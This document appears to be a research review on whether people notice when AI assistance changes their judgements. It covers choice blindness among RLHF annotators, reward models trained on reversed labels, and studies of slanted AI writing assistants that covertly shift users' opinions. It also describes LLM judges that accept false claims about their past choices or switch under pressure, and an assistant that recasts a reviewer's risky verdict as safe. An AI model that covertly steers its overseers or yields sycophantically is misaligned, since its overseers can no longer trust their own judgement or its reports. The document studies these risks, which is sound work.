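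Some people who could not identify the swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice, which Wu interprets as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that they settled on a reason while choosing and then typed it without rereading the reply on the page. If so, they reported their real reasons correctly. Although 91% of swaps went unreported, only 21% of the justifications clearly show people inventing reasons for a choice they had not made.

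Even the 21% is approximate, because language models sorted the justifications. Wu checked the first round by hand, but a second group of models moved 13 justifications out of this category.

Twenty participants (40%) showed some awareness of the manipulation. Eleven objected to at least one swap at the time. The other nine described the manipulation only in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed earlier and kept quiet, or the questions may have prompted them to work it out.

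Replacing the annotators with AI judges would bring different problems. Wu had 15 language models, most of them now superseded, compare replies and then told each model that it had preferred the reply it had actually rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. But when that answer gave only the choice, without reasoning, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim in 52% of cases, up from 1.5%. In another test, Wu stated each model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, and the median model switched in 91% of cases.

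### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested what happens when the preferences used in training are wrong. The model that predicts people's preferences in RLHF, called the reward model, gives each reply a score, r. Under the standard formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels, then tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels. The usual measure, pairwise accuracy, is how often the model gives the higher score to the reply people preferred.

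Reversing labels lowered accuracy only slightly. The smaller of two models lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30% reversed. But its average margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss this damage.

However, stable accuracy partly reflects the model's real ability to learn despite random label errors, which is reassuring. If fewer than 50% of labels are randomly reversed, the margin shrinks but the same reply should still come out ahead. For example, if 80% of people prefer reply A and a random 30% of labels are reversed, A still wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons.

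Errors in close cases did more harm than errors in clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two replies had the closest scores, the smaller model disagreed on 40% of test pairs with its counterpart trained on uncorrupted labels, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the widest margins. This matters because people's judgements are probably least stable when two replies are hard to tell apart.

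To test whether the damage affected the replies a system would give, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The uncorrupted reward model scored the picks of a model trained with half its labels reversed no higher than random picks. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks still rose as it had more replies to choose from, but this happens with any scoring system, because the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of eight. Rising scores are therefore no evidence that the replies are improving.

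The experiment on people suggests that annotators would be poor at catching a reversed label if someone showed it to them later. It does not show that they produce such labels, because the swap happened after they had picked a reply, and missing it did not by itself make the original label wrong. Wu cites a scoring bug that caused such errors in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data. Correcting the bug changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by manual inspection, months after release.

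Wu also reports that participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and suggests that many labels may be unstable. But the match rate could also be low because different people consistently prefer different replies. Telling these explanations apart would require asking the same person twice.

### Did they really not notice?

People miss some swaps because their preferences are weak. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that counts more than 60 choice blindness studies, reports that people generally catch more swaps when they strongly prefer one option and when the options differ. Wu's participants had no stake in the replies they compared, and some of those replies may have been much alike, since the selection rule excluded a pair only if the wording differed by a tenth or less. A swap between two mediocre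 answers is much harder to notice than one between a safe program and a dangerous one. The moral survey shows, though, that people with strong opinions can also miss a swap.

People also miss more swaps when they trust the record of their choices. In one experiment in Vogel's thesis, 200 people chose between faces online, and half were warned that some of their choices would be swapped. The warned group still missed 24% of the swaps, while the unwarned group missed 58%. In the unwarned group, people who completed more trials before the first swap were less likely to notice it.

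*Depolarizing American voters*, a pair of experiments on political attitudes, found a similar pattern. Participants corrected 12% of the changes to a paper survey but 41% in the second experiment, which used a computer. The two designs differed in several ways, but one suggested explanation is that people know computers malfunction and don't expect ink on paper to change. If so, people who accept a swapped answer are sensibly inferring that it is probably theirs because they filled in the form.

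People can make the same kind of inference and reject a choice that was theirs. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) had participants choose a face by moving a cursor to it. On some trials the program dragged the cursor to the other position but showed the face they had wanted there. Participants rejected it 59% of the time, and were very confident when they did. They seem to have relied more on where the cursor went than on their memory of the face.

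Politeness is a less convincing explanation. Moore and Haggard suspected that participants noticed the swap but did not want to tell the experimenter. Vogel and colleagues gave participants a button to say that they preferred the other face, but participants still accepted 77% of ordinary swaps. Several studies have found no link between failing to notice swaps and a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

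Even so, Wu's scoring may have missed some people who had doubts. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the reply shown was not the one they had selected. Criticising the reply was not enough. Participants who were paid to finish the task may have suspected a swap but preferred not to say so.

Some people may detect a swap without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of this from people's behaviour and from their pupils, which can widen when something surprises them. By contrast, an earlier eye-tracking study that Vogel describes found that pupils responded to the swaps people reported, but hardly at all to the ones they did not. In Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they had not detected the alteration. This suggests that some trace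 of the original answer remained, although it does not show that people knew what had happened.

Wu considers it immaterial to RLHF whether a person misses an error or notices it and says nothing, since the error stays in the data either way. The distinction matters a great deal for self-report, because a better question might get someone who noticed the swap but kept quiet to say what she chose, while someone who did not notice would have nothing to add.

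The 9% figure comes from 50 people on one website, working with one dataset, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often professional annotators would notice a swap. Annotation platforms often leave both replies on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot, and many never ask for a written reason. There is much more evidence for the wider finding that people miss many swaps.

### A mistake about the choice, or a new choice?

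Philosophers disagree about what a person who misses a swap gets wrong. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, describe two possibilities, which they call choice error and choice change. In choice error, the person still prefers the option she picked but wrongly believes she picked the other. In choice change, she comes to prefer the swapped option because she believes she chose it. She is right about her current preference but does not know it is new.

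Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think choice change explains at least some cases, especially moral and political ones. They argue that we should accept what people sincerely say they prefer unless there is a good reason not to, and that having preferred something else a few minutes earlier is not one. They also note that people's later answers tend to fit the swapped choice, as in the study where attitudes had shifted a week later.

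The evidence on faces is more mixed. Some experiments have found that people later choose the face they were wrongly told they had preferred, but Vogel and colleagues found no reliable change after ordinary swaps. In another experiment that Vogel describes, pairs of people chose a flatmate together from photographs. When neither person noticed a swap, the pair's later joint choices shifted, but each person's private preferences stayed the same. They may have been sticking to what they thought they had agreed.

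Under both accounts, the person is wrong about what she chose a moment ago, but the remedy differs. If an overseer has made a choice error, she still holds her original judgement and may give it again if she judges the case again. If her preference has changed, her second judgement will match the false record, and asking her to explain it may make the change last longer. Only a record made before the swap would show what she first thought.

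### From swapped records to AI assistance

When an AI assistant persuades an overseer, she changes her own verdict after reading its argument, and she knows what her new verdict is. To report the assistant's influence, she has to estimate Y(0), an unassisted verdict that she may never have reached. Detecting a swap is a different task, which only requires comparing the option in front of her with one she picked seconds earlier. People could be good at one task and bad at the other, so the 9% is not an estimate of how often overseers notice persuasion.

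The experiments undermine two reassurances an overseer might offer. She may explain her verdict fluently, confidently and in detail, but people explain choices they never made in much the same way. She may also be sure that she would notice if something had interfered with her judgement, but most of the participants who had just missed every swap were also sure that they would notice one.

The findings apply most directly when an assistant restates the overseer's own judgement. Suppose a reviewer tells an assistant that a code change looks risky but tolerable, and the assistant drafts her report describing the change as safe. She skims the draft, takes it for her own view and signs it. If her manager then asks why the change is safe, she may well find reasons, and the political experiments suggest that giving them could make her more likely to believe a week later that it is safe. Anyone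 checking what she had originally concluded would need her earlier message, because her signature shows only that she accepted the draft.

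## Do people know when they have been persuaded?

Psychologists have found that people who change their minds often misremember what they thought before and overlook what persuaded them. Even those who suspect that something influenced them can fail to undo its effect.

### The old opinion, remembered as the new one

People can try to tell whether they have been persuaded by comparing their present view with the one they remember holding. In 1970, the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell tested whether people can do this. They asked students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. A week later, the students wrote essays against their own position, and those who felt they had a choice about writing moved towards the position they had argued for. Bem and McConnell then asked some students for their current opinion and others for the opinion they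 had given a week earlier. The recalled opinions matched the current ones. *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* (Wood, 1982) cites this result as evidence that people recall their earlier attitudes as similar to their present ones, even when their attitudes have just changed.

George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) studied persuasion through live argument, which is closer to what an AI assistant provides. According to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, they first asked high-school students about a range of social issues, including bussing children between schools to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed bussing in groups that were either all for it or all against it. Each group included a well-prepared student who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued the opposite side. The other students' opinions moved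 sharply towards his. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned them that they would check. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered accurately. Students who had been in one and had originally favoured bussing recalled having been, on average, against it.

A more recent study, *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018), supports the finding. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams had students read a one-sided text about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Students whose beliefs shifted tended to remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been.

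People can also overestimate how much they have changed. In 1984, Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who took a course in study skills. Afterwards, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course look more helpful than it was. Ross later proposed that people work backwards from what they think now, using a theory about whether they are likely to have changed. People expect their opinions to be stable and training to work. A reviewer who sees an AI summary as background may therefore remember having held her present view all along. One who has just persuaded her manager to buy the tool may remember being more confused without it than she was.

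How well the earlier view survives probably depends on how much there was to remember. Wood suggests that the lasting effect of a newly inferred attitude depends on how easily people can retrieve the original attitude and the information behind it. A reviewer who spends an hour on a code change and lists her worries before opening the summary has much more to recall than if she had only felt vaguely uneasy about the file names.

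### Looking inward for bias

A reviewer who cannot recall her earlier verdict might instead ask herself whether anything has biased her current one. Her answer is hard to trust because people tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot.

For *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight well-documented biases to 24 Stanford students, using the neutral word "tendency". On a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant "somewhat", the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. When 30 students in the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates, the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85). Both classes therefore acknowledged some bias in themselves.

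The gap disappeared for failings that people notice in themselves. Students rated themselves no better than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport rated themselves less biased than other travellers only on biases that are hard to notice in oneself or that look bad. The two groups overlapped too much for the survey to show which quality mattered more. An AI assistant's influence on an overseer is probably both hard for the overseer to notice and unflattering.

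Another of their experiments is closer to an overseer's problem because people rated one specific influence on a judgement they had just made. Twenty pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one, then asked both how valid the test was. In 15 pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid, and the average ratings in those pairs were 4.53 out of 7 for high scorers and 2.13 for low scorers. All the students then read about people's tendency to favour tests they do well on. Students in the 15 pairs rated the influence of their own score on their own judgement at 3.57 out of 7, and the influence of their partner's score on their partner's judgement at 4.30.

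The result is modest. A second question, about a "self-protective" tendency, produced a smaller gap that could easily have been due to chance. Also, most of the difference came from high-scoring students, who saw far more bias in a partner who had done badly and dismissed the test. Low-scoring students saw almost as much bias in themselves as in their partners.

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler traced the blind spot to an "introspection illusion". People judge their own bias mainly by examining their thoughts, but when they judge other people, they don't give thoughts the same priority over behaviour. If a bias works unconsciously, people find no sign of it in their thoughts and take this as evidence that they were fair. The blind spot remained even when observers could read what the other person had been thinking, so lack of access to other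 people's thoughts does not fully explain it.

In a review of this research, Pronin (2007) also attributes the blind spot to people's conviction that they see things as they are, which leads them to assume that anyone who disagrees must be biased. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) likewise argues that the blind spot comes from more than wanting to think well of oneself.

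The science writer Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, gives an example of the illusion. A senior neuroscientist who used AI feedback on her grant proposals told him she was not worried about its influence, because her "mind is active" and she did not feel beholden to the comments. Requarth admits that he also judges whether AI is influencing him by whether it feels that way. He points out that an expert can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions from the ones she started with.

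### When "less biased than average" is true

Many people who say they are less biased than average are right. If "average" means the person in the middle, about half of any group is less biased than that. The usual questionnaire cannot separate these people from those who are fooling themselves. According to *Bias blind spot*, an online guide to the scale, people rate themselves and the average American on 14 biases, and the score is

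blind spot = average of (rating of the average American − rating of self).

This formula doesn't measure how biased the person actually is. A careful thinker who describes herself accurately gets the same positive score as a careless one who flatters himself.

Pronin and colleagues asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with their peers on six traits, such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that their own ratings were too generous, while the other 60 said their ratings were accurate or even too modest. If these students were typical of Stanford, about 45 of the 91 were better than the middle student. In that case, at least 15 of the 60 were wrong about being better than average, but as many as 45 could have been right, and the experiment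 cannot show which ones.

The Skeptic's Dictionary, citing research by Richard West and colleagues, notes that most cognitive biases are less common among people with greater cognitive sophistication. A highly capable overseer may therefore have good reason to think herself less biased than most. But West and colleagues (2012) found that people without a bias blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic biases, so an overseer who thinks she is as biased as anyone else won't necessarily avoid them either.

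Later researchers have reproduced the blind spot many times, but they disagree about what causes it. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) compared several explanations in two experiments. The gap between self and others appeared clearly, and the best-supported explanation was that it comes largely from how people interpret questions comparing themselves with others. If so, the survey questions create part of the blind spot. The experiment with the bogus test is less open to this objection because the students were judging a real influence, but it was very small.

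### Other people seem easier to persuade

Research on mass media has found a similar gap for persuasion. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), W. Phillips Davison proposed that people expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves. He began with a story from the Second World War, in which Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers on Iwo Jima, urging them not to risk their lives in a white man's war. The unit, which had white officers, withdrew the next day, although Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had affected the soldiers.

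Davison's experiments were small and informal, but Bryant Paul, Michael Salwen and Michel Dupagne (2000) combined 32 studies and found that the gap was substantial on average. The gap shrinks or reverses when people think it is good to be influenced, as with a public health campaign. An overseer might therefore admit that an AI critique helped her find a bug but deny that its reassuring tone relaxed her.

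When people say that persuasion affects others more than themselves, they may be underestimating the effect on themselves or overestimating the effect on others. Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton (2008) tested which was happening. One group of students rated how much they and their classmates agreed with statements about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. A second group first read conspiracy theories about her death, then rated their own and their classmates' current agreement and what they thought it had been before the reading. The first group's ratings indicated what the second group would probably have said without the reading. Students judged the change in their classmates accurately but underestimated the change in themselves, because they recalled their earlier views as closer to the conspiracy theories than those views had probably been.

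One experiment on undergraduates and conspiracy theories suggests that an overseer might learn more about her own susceptibility by asking how the assistant would affect a typical colleague. It cannot establish how well this would work for professionals reading AI critiques. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, similarly suggest that people consider how others see them and observe their own behaviour, though they warn that both methods face major obstacles.

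Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2002) studied the "illusion of invulnerability", people's belief that deceptive persuasion works on others but not on them. They taught students to spot advertisements that relied on false authorities, such as people posing as experts. Students resisted these advertisements most when the researchers first showed them that a similar one had just fooled them. Telling students that they were vulnerable worked less well. Many seem to have accepted that the trick works but still believed it wouldn't work on them.

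### What correction requires

*Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (Wilson and Brekke, 1994) defines mental contamination as an unwanted judgement, emotion or behaviour that results from mental processing a person is unaware of or cannot control. To correct it, the person must notice the unwanted influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their response. An overseer who accepts that an AI assistant may have swayed her would need to meet the same conditions to undo the effect.

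Suppose a reviewer reads an AI critique of a code change. The critique correctly identifies four small faults and describes the change as otherwise low risk, but does not mention that the change weakens a permission check. The reviewer wants to use the four findings and disregard the unjustified reassurance about the rest.

The reviewer can notice the reassurance only if she remembers that it came from the assistant's critique. *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts* (Mirny and Spiller, 2025) reports 13 preregistered experiments in which 7,510 people were better at remembering who expressed an opinion than who stated a fact. Mirny and Spiller's explanation is that an opinion reveals more about the person who holds it. The reviewer may therefore remember that the assistant called the code clumsy, but later treat "no other part of the program uses this function" as something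 she checked herself.

The form of the critique could matter too. *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) proposes that contamination is more likely when the unwanted influence comes from a source similar to the one a person is trying to use. A critique that uses the reviewer's own checklist and vocabulary may therefore be harder to separate from her own thoughts than one in an unfamiliar format. *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias* (Marks and Arkes, 2010) reports eight experiments on hindsight, in which people's success in disregarding information depended on whether they confused its source.

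She may also see no need to correct anything. Bet On It's *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality* quotes Wilson and Brekke's description of an assumption, going back to Descartes, that people first understand a claim and then freely decide whether to believe it. On this view, reading something false is harmless because the reader can always reject it afterwards. A reviewer who thinks this way will consider the critique dealt with once she has checked its four faults. A deadline gives her another reason to leave her verdict alone.

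Knowing the direction and size of the influence is harder still. Let I be the true influence, Y(1) − Y(0), and let Î be her estimate of it. If she corrects by subtracting her estimate, her new verdict is Y(1) − Î, which differs from her unassisted verdict by

(Y(1) − Î) − Y(0) = I − Î.

Correcting for a critique's influence brings an overseer closer to Y(0), the judgement she would have made without it, only if her estimate of the influence has the right sign and is less than twice the true size. For example, if she would have put the chance of a serious fault at 30% without the critique but puts it at 10% after reading it, the influence is −20 points, and the correction helps only if her estimate is between 0 and −40 points.

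| What she thinks the critique did | Corrected estimate | Distance from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered her estimate by 5 points | 15% | 15 points |
| Lowered it by 20 points | 30% | 0 points |
| Lowered it by 50 points | 60% | 30 points |
| Raised it by 5 points | 5% | 25 points |

Without any correction, she would be 20 points away. The mistake in the last row is easy to make because a list of faults seems likely to make a reader more worried. Reaching 30% is worthwhile only if the influence was unwanted. If the critique had reassured her by pointing to a test that ruled out the serious fault, correcting for its influence would discard good evidence.

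Even if an overseer knows exactly how much a critique swayed her, she may be unable to correct for it. She can subtract 20 points from a probability, but she can't easily forget which parts of the work the critique pointed to. Wilson and Dunn report that people who try to suppress a thought often fail, and that the thought can become more prominent when they are busy with something else. Some studies have found that suppression works when people have attention to spare, but overseers with a long queue of reviews may not have any.

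In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke say that making people aware of a possible bias in experiments sometimes eliminated it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing. Their main example of over-correction comes from priming. People who have recently thought about kindness, for instance, tend to rate a stranger as kinder. But when people realised that kind thoughts were on their minds for an arbitrary reason, they often rated the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would have.

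The evidence for that example has weakened since 1994. In 2018, a large group of laboratories repeated one of the classic priming experiments behind it, by Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer, and found almost no effect. If the priming effect is unreliable, so is the evidence about how people correct for it. Correcting for more influence than there was would still push a judgement too far the other way, but these studies don't establish that this is common among overseers.

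Econlib's post suggests that an economist might see a mix of under-correction and over-correction as a sign of rationality, presumably because the errors could cancel out. This would partly reassure a developer who trains a model on thousands of people's ratings, but it would not help with a single decision to release a program. The errors also would not cancel if most overseers failed to notice the influence at all.

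### Estate agents and the listed price

The best-known case of professionals overlooking an influence on their judgement is a 1987 study of estate agents by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale. They studied anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimates towards it. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes how dozens of agents in Tucson, Arizona, spent 20 minutes touring one of two houses with a ten-page packet of the usual information about the house and its neighbours. The packets for each house differed only in the listed price, which the researchers set above or below the official valuation. The table shows the agents' average estimates for a house officially valued at $135,000.

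| Listed price | Agents' estimate of its value | Selling price they recommended |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 |

Raising a house's listed price by $30,000 raised real estate agents' valuations by about $14,500, with most of the increase coming between the two lowest listed prices. When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for the three most important considerations behind their valuations, only one in ten mentioned the listed price.

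Requarth writes that the agents relied on the listed price as heavily as students did, but that the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. Leaving the price out of a top three is weaker evidence than a denial, since an agent might have ranked it fourth. Plous adds that some agents may have been reluctant to admit relying on someone else's price, though he thinks many were unaware that they had. The agents could therefore have left it out because of professional norms as much as poor introspection. A listed price can also be useful evidence in a real market, because sellers may know things about a house that a visitor does not.

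The anchoring effect itself has been found repeatedly. The Many Labs project (2014), which repeated classic experiments with 36 groups of participants, found strong anchoring effects. Filippova's *Higher CV Worth the Price* lists several later property experiments that also found anchoring, and Black's *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited* (1997) found that negotiators familiar with property often based their expectations on the asking price. Expertise may still offer some protection. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019) reported an anchoring index, which measures how far estimates follow the anchor, of 67% for agents and 86% for students. The paper suggests that the agents used the price unconsciously while the students relied on it deliberately, but the index alone cannot show this.

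The agents also thought the listed price was too high, whichever price they saw, and recommended a lower one, so they could truthfully have said that they disagreed with it. Similarly, an overseer who sees an AI assistant rate an answer 9 out of 10 and gives it a 7 may feel that she has judged for herself, even if she would have given it a 4 without seeing the 9.

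## Do users notice when AI assistance changes their views?

People who use a one-sided AI assistant tend to think it is fair. Most of them deny that it influenced them, even when it has shifted their group's average opinion. Neither result proves that they were wrong about its effect on them. Someone can miss the slant and still hold the view she would have held anyway, or notice it and change her mind. To show that people misjudge an assistant's effect, researchers have to measure the effect and compare it with what people report. Among the main studies of ordinary users, only an experiment on moral advice and another on moving dots do this directly.

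### Writing with a one-sided assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people in the United States wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to favour the view that social media is good for society for half of these people, and that it is bad for the other half. Independent judges read a sample of the suggestions and rated 86% of the full sentences in it as supporting the intended side.

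Afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed with the statements "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" and "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument".

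| Answer | Assistant shared their view | Assistant opposed their view |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Assistant inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

Most people did not notice that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

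The answers about influence are harder to interpret. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who thought social media was good by ten percentage points, so it may have changed the answers of only one person in ten. Between a fifth and a third of participants said it had influenced them. Most of those who denied any influence could therefore have been right, but this is uncertain because the ten-point rise doesn't count people whose views shifted without changing their answer, and any changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

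The statement about influence also mixes several questions. A participant could truthfully agree with the statement if she had only borrowed an argument to support an opinion she already held. A participant who changed her opinion but wrote every word herself might not know how to answer.

It is also uncertain which participants already agreed with the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only at the end, to avoid committing them to a position before they wrote, and found that the assistant had slightly shifted these recollections too. Some people may have just adopted a view and remembered holding it all along, like the students in the older persuasion experiments.

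Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, including Jakesch, took the idea further in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without help.

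On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the people who wrote alone. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

About 30% of people in the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. But in the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that also happened here, the people who accepted none were more likely than average to oppose testing at the start, which makes their shift even harder to attribute to self-selection.

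In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions with a conservative or liberal slant, depending on the topic. Participants' views moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's views did not shift.

Most people who saw the slanted suggestions said the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and a majority completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The average shift of nearly half a point makes these denials look doubtful. If everyone moved a little, everyone who denied any influence was wrong. If each person moved either one point or not at all, nearly half must have moved, and it is just possible that these were mostly the people who admitted being influenced.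 The group results strongly suggest that many people misjudged the assistant's effect, but they don't identify which people did.

A better test would compare each person's change of opinion with what they said about the assistant. The second experiment makes this possible because it recorded opinions beforehand. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people's survey answers can change over a few weeks without any AI.

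### Warnings about the slant

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues expected people to resist the suggestions if they knew about the slant. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about it before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift.

Knowing that an assistant is biased may therefore do little to protect people from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about chatbots that flatter their users. But in one paper, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which reports two experiments with 3,208 people, a general warning cut the change in attitudes and beliefs by about 46%.

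One possible reason for the failure is that people can't tell from a warning how far the assistant has moved their views, so they may not know how much to correct. They may also have seen no need to correct, because the death penalty is a matter of values as well as facts. Someone who found an argument persuasive could reasonably keep her new opinion after learning that the argument came from a biased source.

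Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify why opinions shifted, and suggested three possible reasons. People may consciously adjust the opinion they report to match what they have written, in which case they might admit it if asked tactfully. They may instead infer their opinion from their own essay and overlook the assistant's part in shaping it. Or writing may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily, and people may mistake these for their own thoughts. In the last two cases, they would sincerely deny that the assistant had influenced them.

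An overseer who uses autocomplete to write her review of an AI system is in much the same position. If the suggestions lean towards approval, she may reject them all and still come to view the system more favourably as she writes.

### Moral advice chosen at random

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested people's estimates of Y(0), the judgement they would have made without help, which nobody could observe. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against.

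The researchers then recruited 1,851 people in the United States and gave each person one of these answers at random, together with a version of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

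The advice influenced judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority verdict. It had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot.

When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. The researchers used these answers to work out the judgement that each person claimed she would have made alone, which can be written Ŷ(0). Because chance decided who received which advice, the true average of Y(0) should have been the same in both groups. If people could discount the advice correctly, the difference

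average Ŷ(0) after advice for the sacrifice − average Ŷ(0) after advice against it

should have been close to zero.

Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of the sacrifice after reading advice in favour, and 40 of another 100 approve after reading advice against it. The advice has created a gap of 20 percentage points. If 58 people in the first group and 42 in the second say they would have approved without any advice, a gap of 16 points remains, so their estimates account for only a fifth of the advice's effect.

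In the real experiment, the gap remained in both versions of the problem and for both supposed sources. It shrank detectably only for people who read a moral adviser's opinion on the bridge version. Participants largely adopted the position they were randomly assigned and believed they would have held it anyway. They were less sure about others, with only 67% thinking that the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

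This is the most direct evidence that people misjudge the influence of AI advice on them, but it has a serious weakness. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People may remember advice more easily when they agree with it. If so, those who favoured the sacrifice but read advice against it were more likely to be excluded, and those who remained in that group would have leaned against the sacrifice even without advice. This could produce a gap in Ŷ(0) even if everyone reported it correctly. The researchers planned the exclusion in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the results, but it could still have caused the gap.

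### Influence that builds up

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 people to study the effects of repeatedly using a biased AI system.

In one experiment, people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The first 50 people called 53% of the sets more sad. An image-recognition system trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias and called 65% of new sets more sad.

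Another 50 people then judged 300 sets each with the system's help. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the system's answer and decided whether to change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time. Their first answers also became more biased, even though they gave these before seeing the system's answer for that set. They called 51% of the sets sad in the first of six blocks and 61% in the last. People who saw answers from other people, who were less biased than the system, showed no such change.

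The verdict an overseer writes down before consulting an AI tool may therefore be an unreliable record of what she would have concluded without AI. If she has worked with the same biased tool for weeks, it may already have affected that verdict. The experiment does not show how long such an effect lasts.

Glickman and Sharot asked about perceived influence in a different experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Participants made 30 estimates alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms. One algorithm was always correct, and one overestimated the percentage by about 25 points on average. The third was about as far off, but erred in both directions. Participants again gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. The table shows how far the participants' own estimates leaned to the right and how far they were from the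 correct answer, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Average lean to the right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 15.03 |
| Accurate | 1.26 | 13.48 |
| Biased | 2.66 | 14.73 |
| Noisy | 1.15 | 14.36 |

At the end, participants answered "To what extent were your responses influenced by the responses of algorithm A?" on a scale from 1 to 7, then did the same for the other two algorithms. They rated the accurate algorithm's influence about one point higher than the biased algorithm's. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, however, the biased algorithm had increased people's bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

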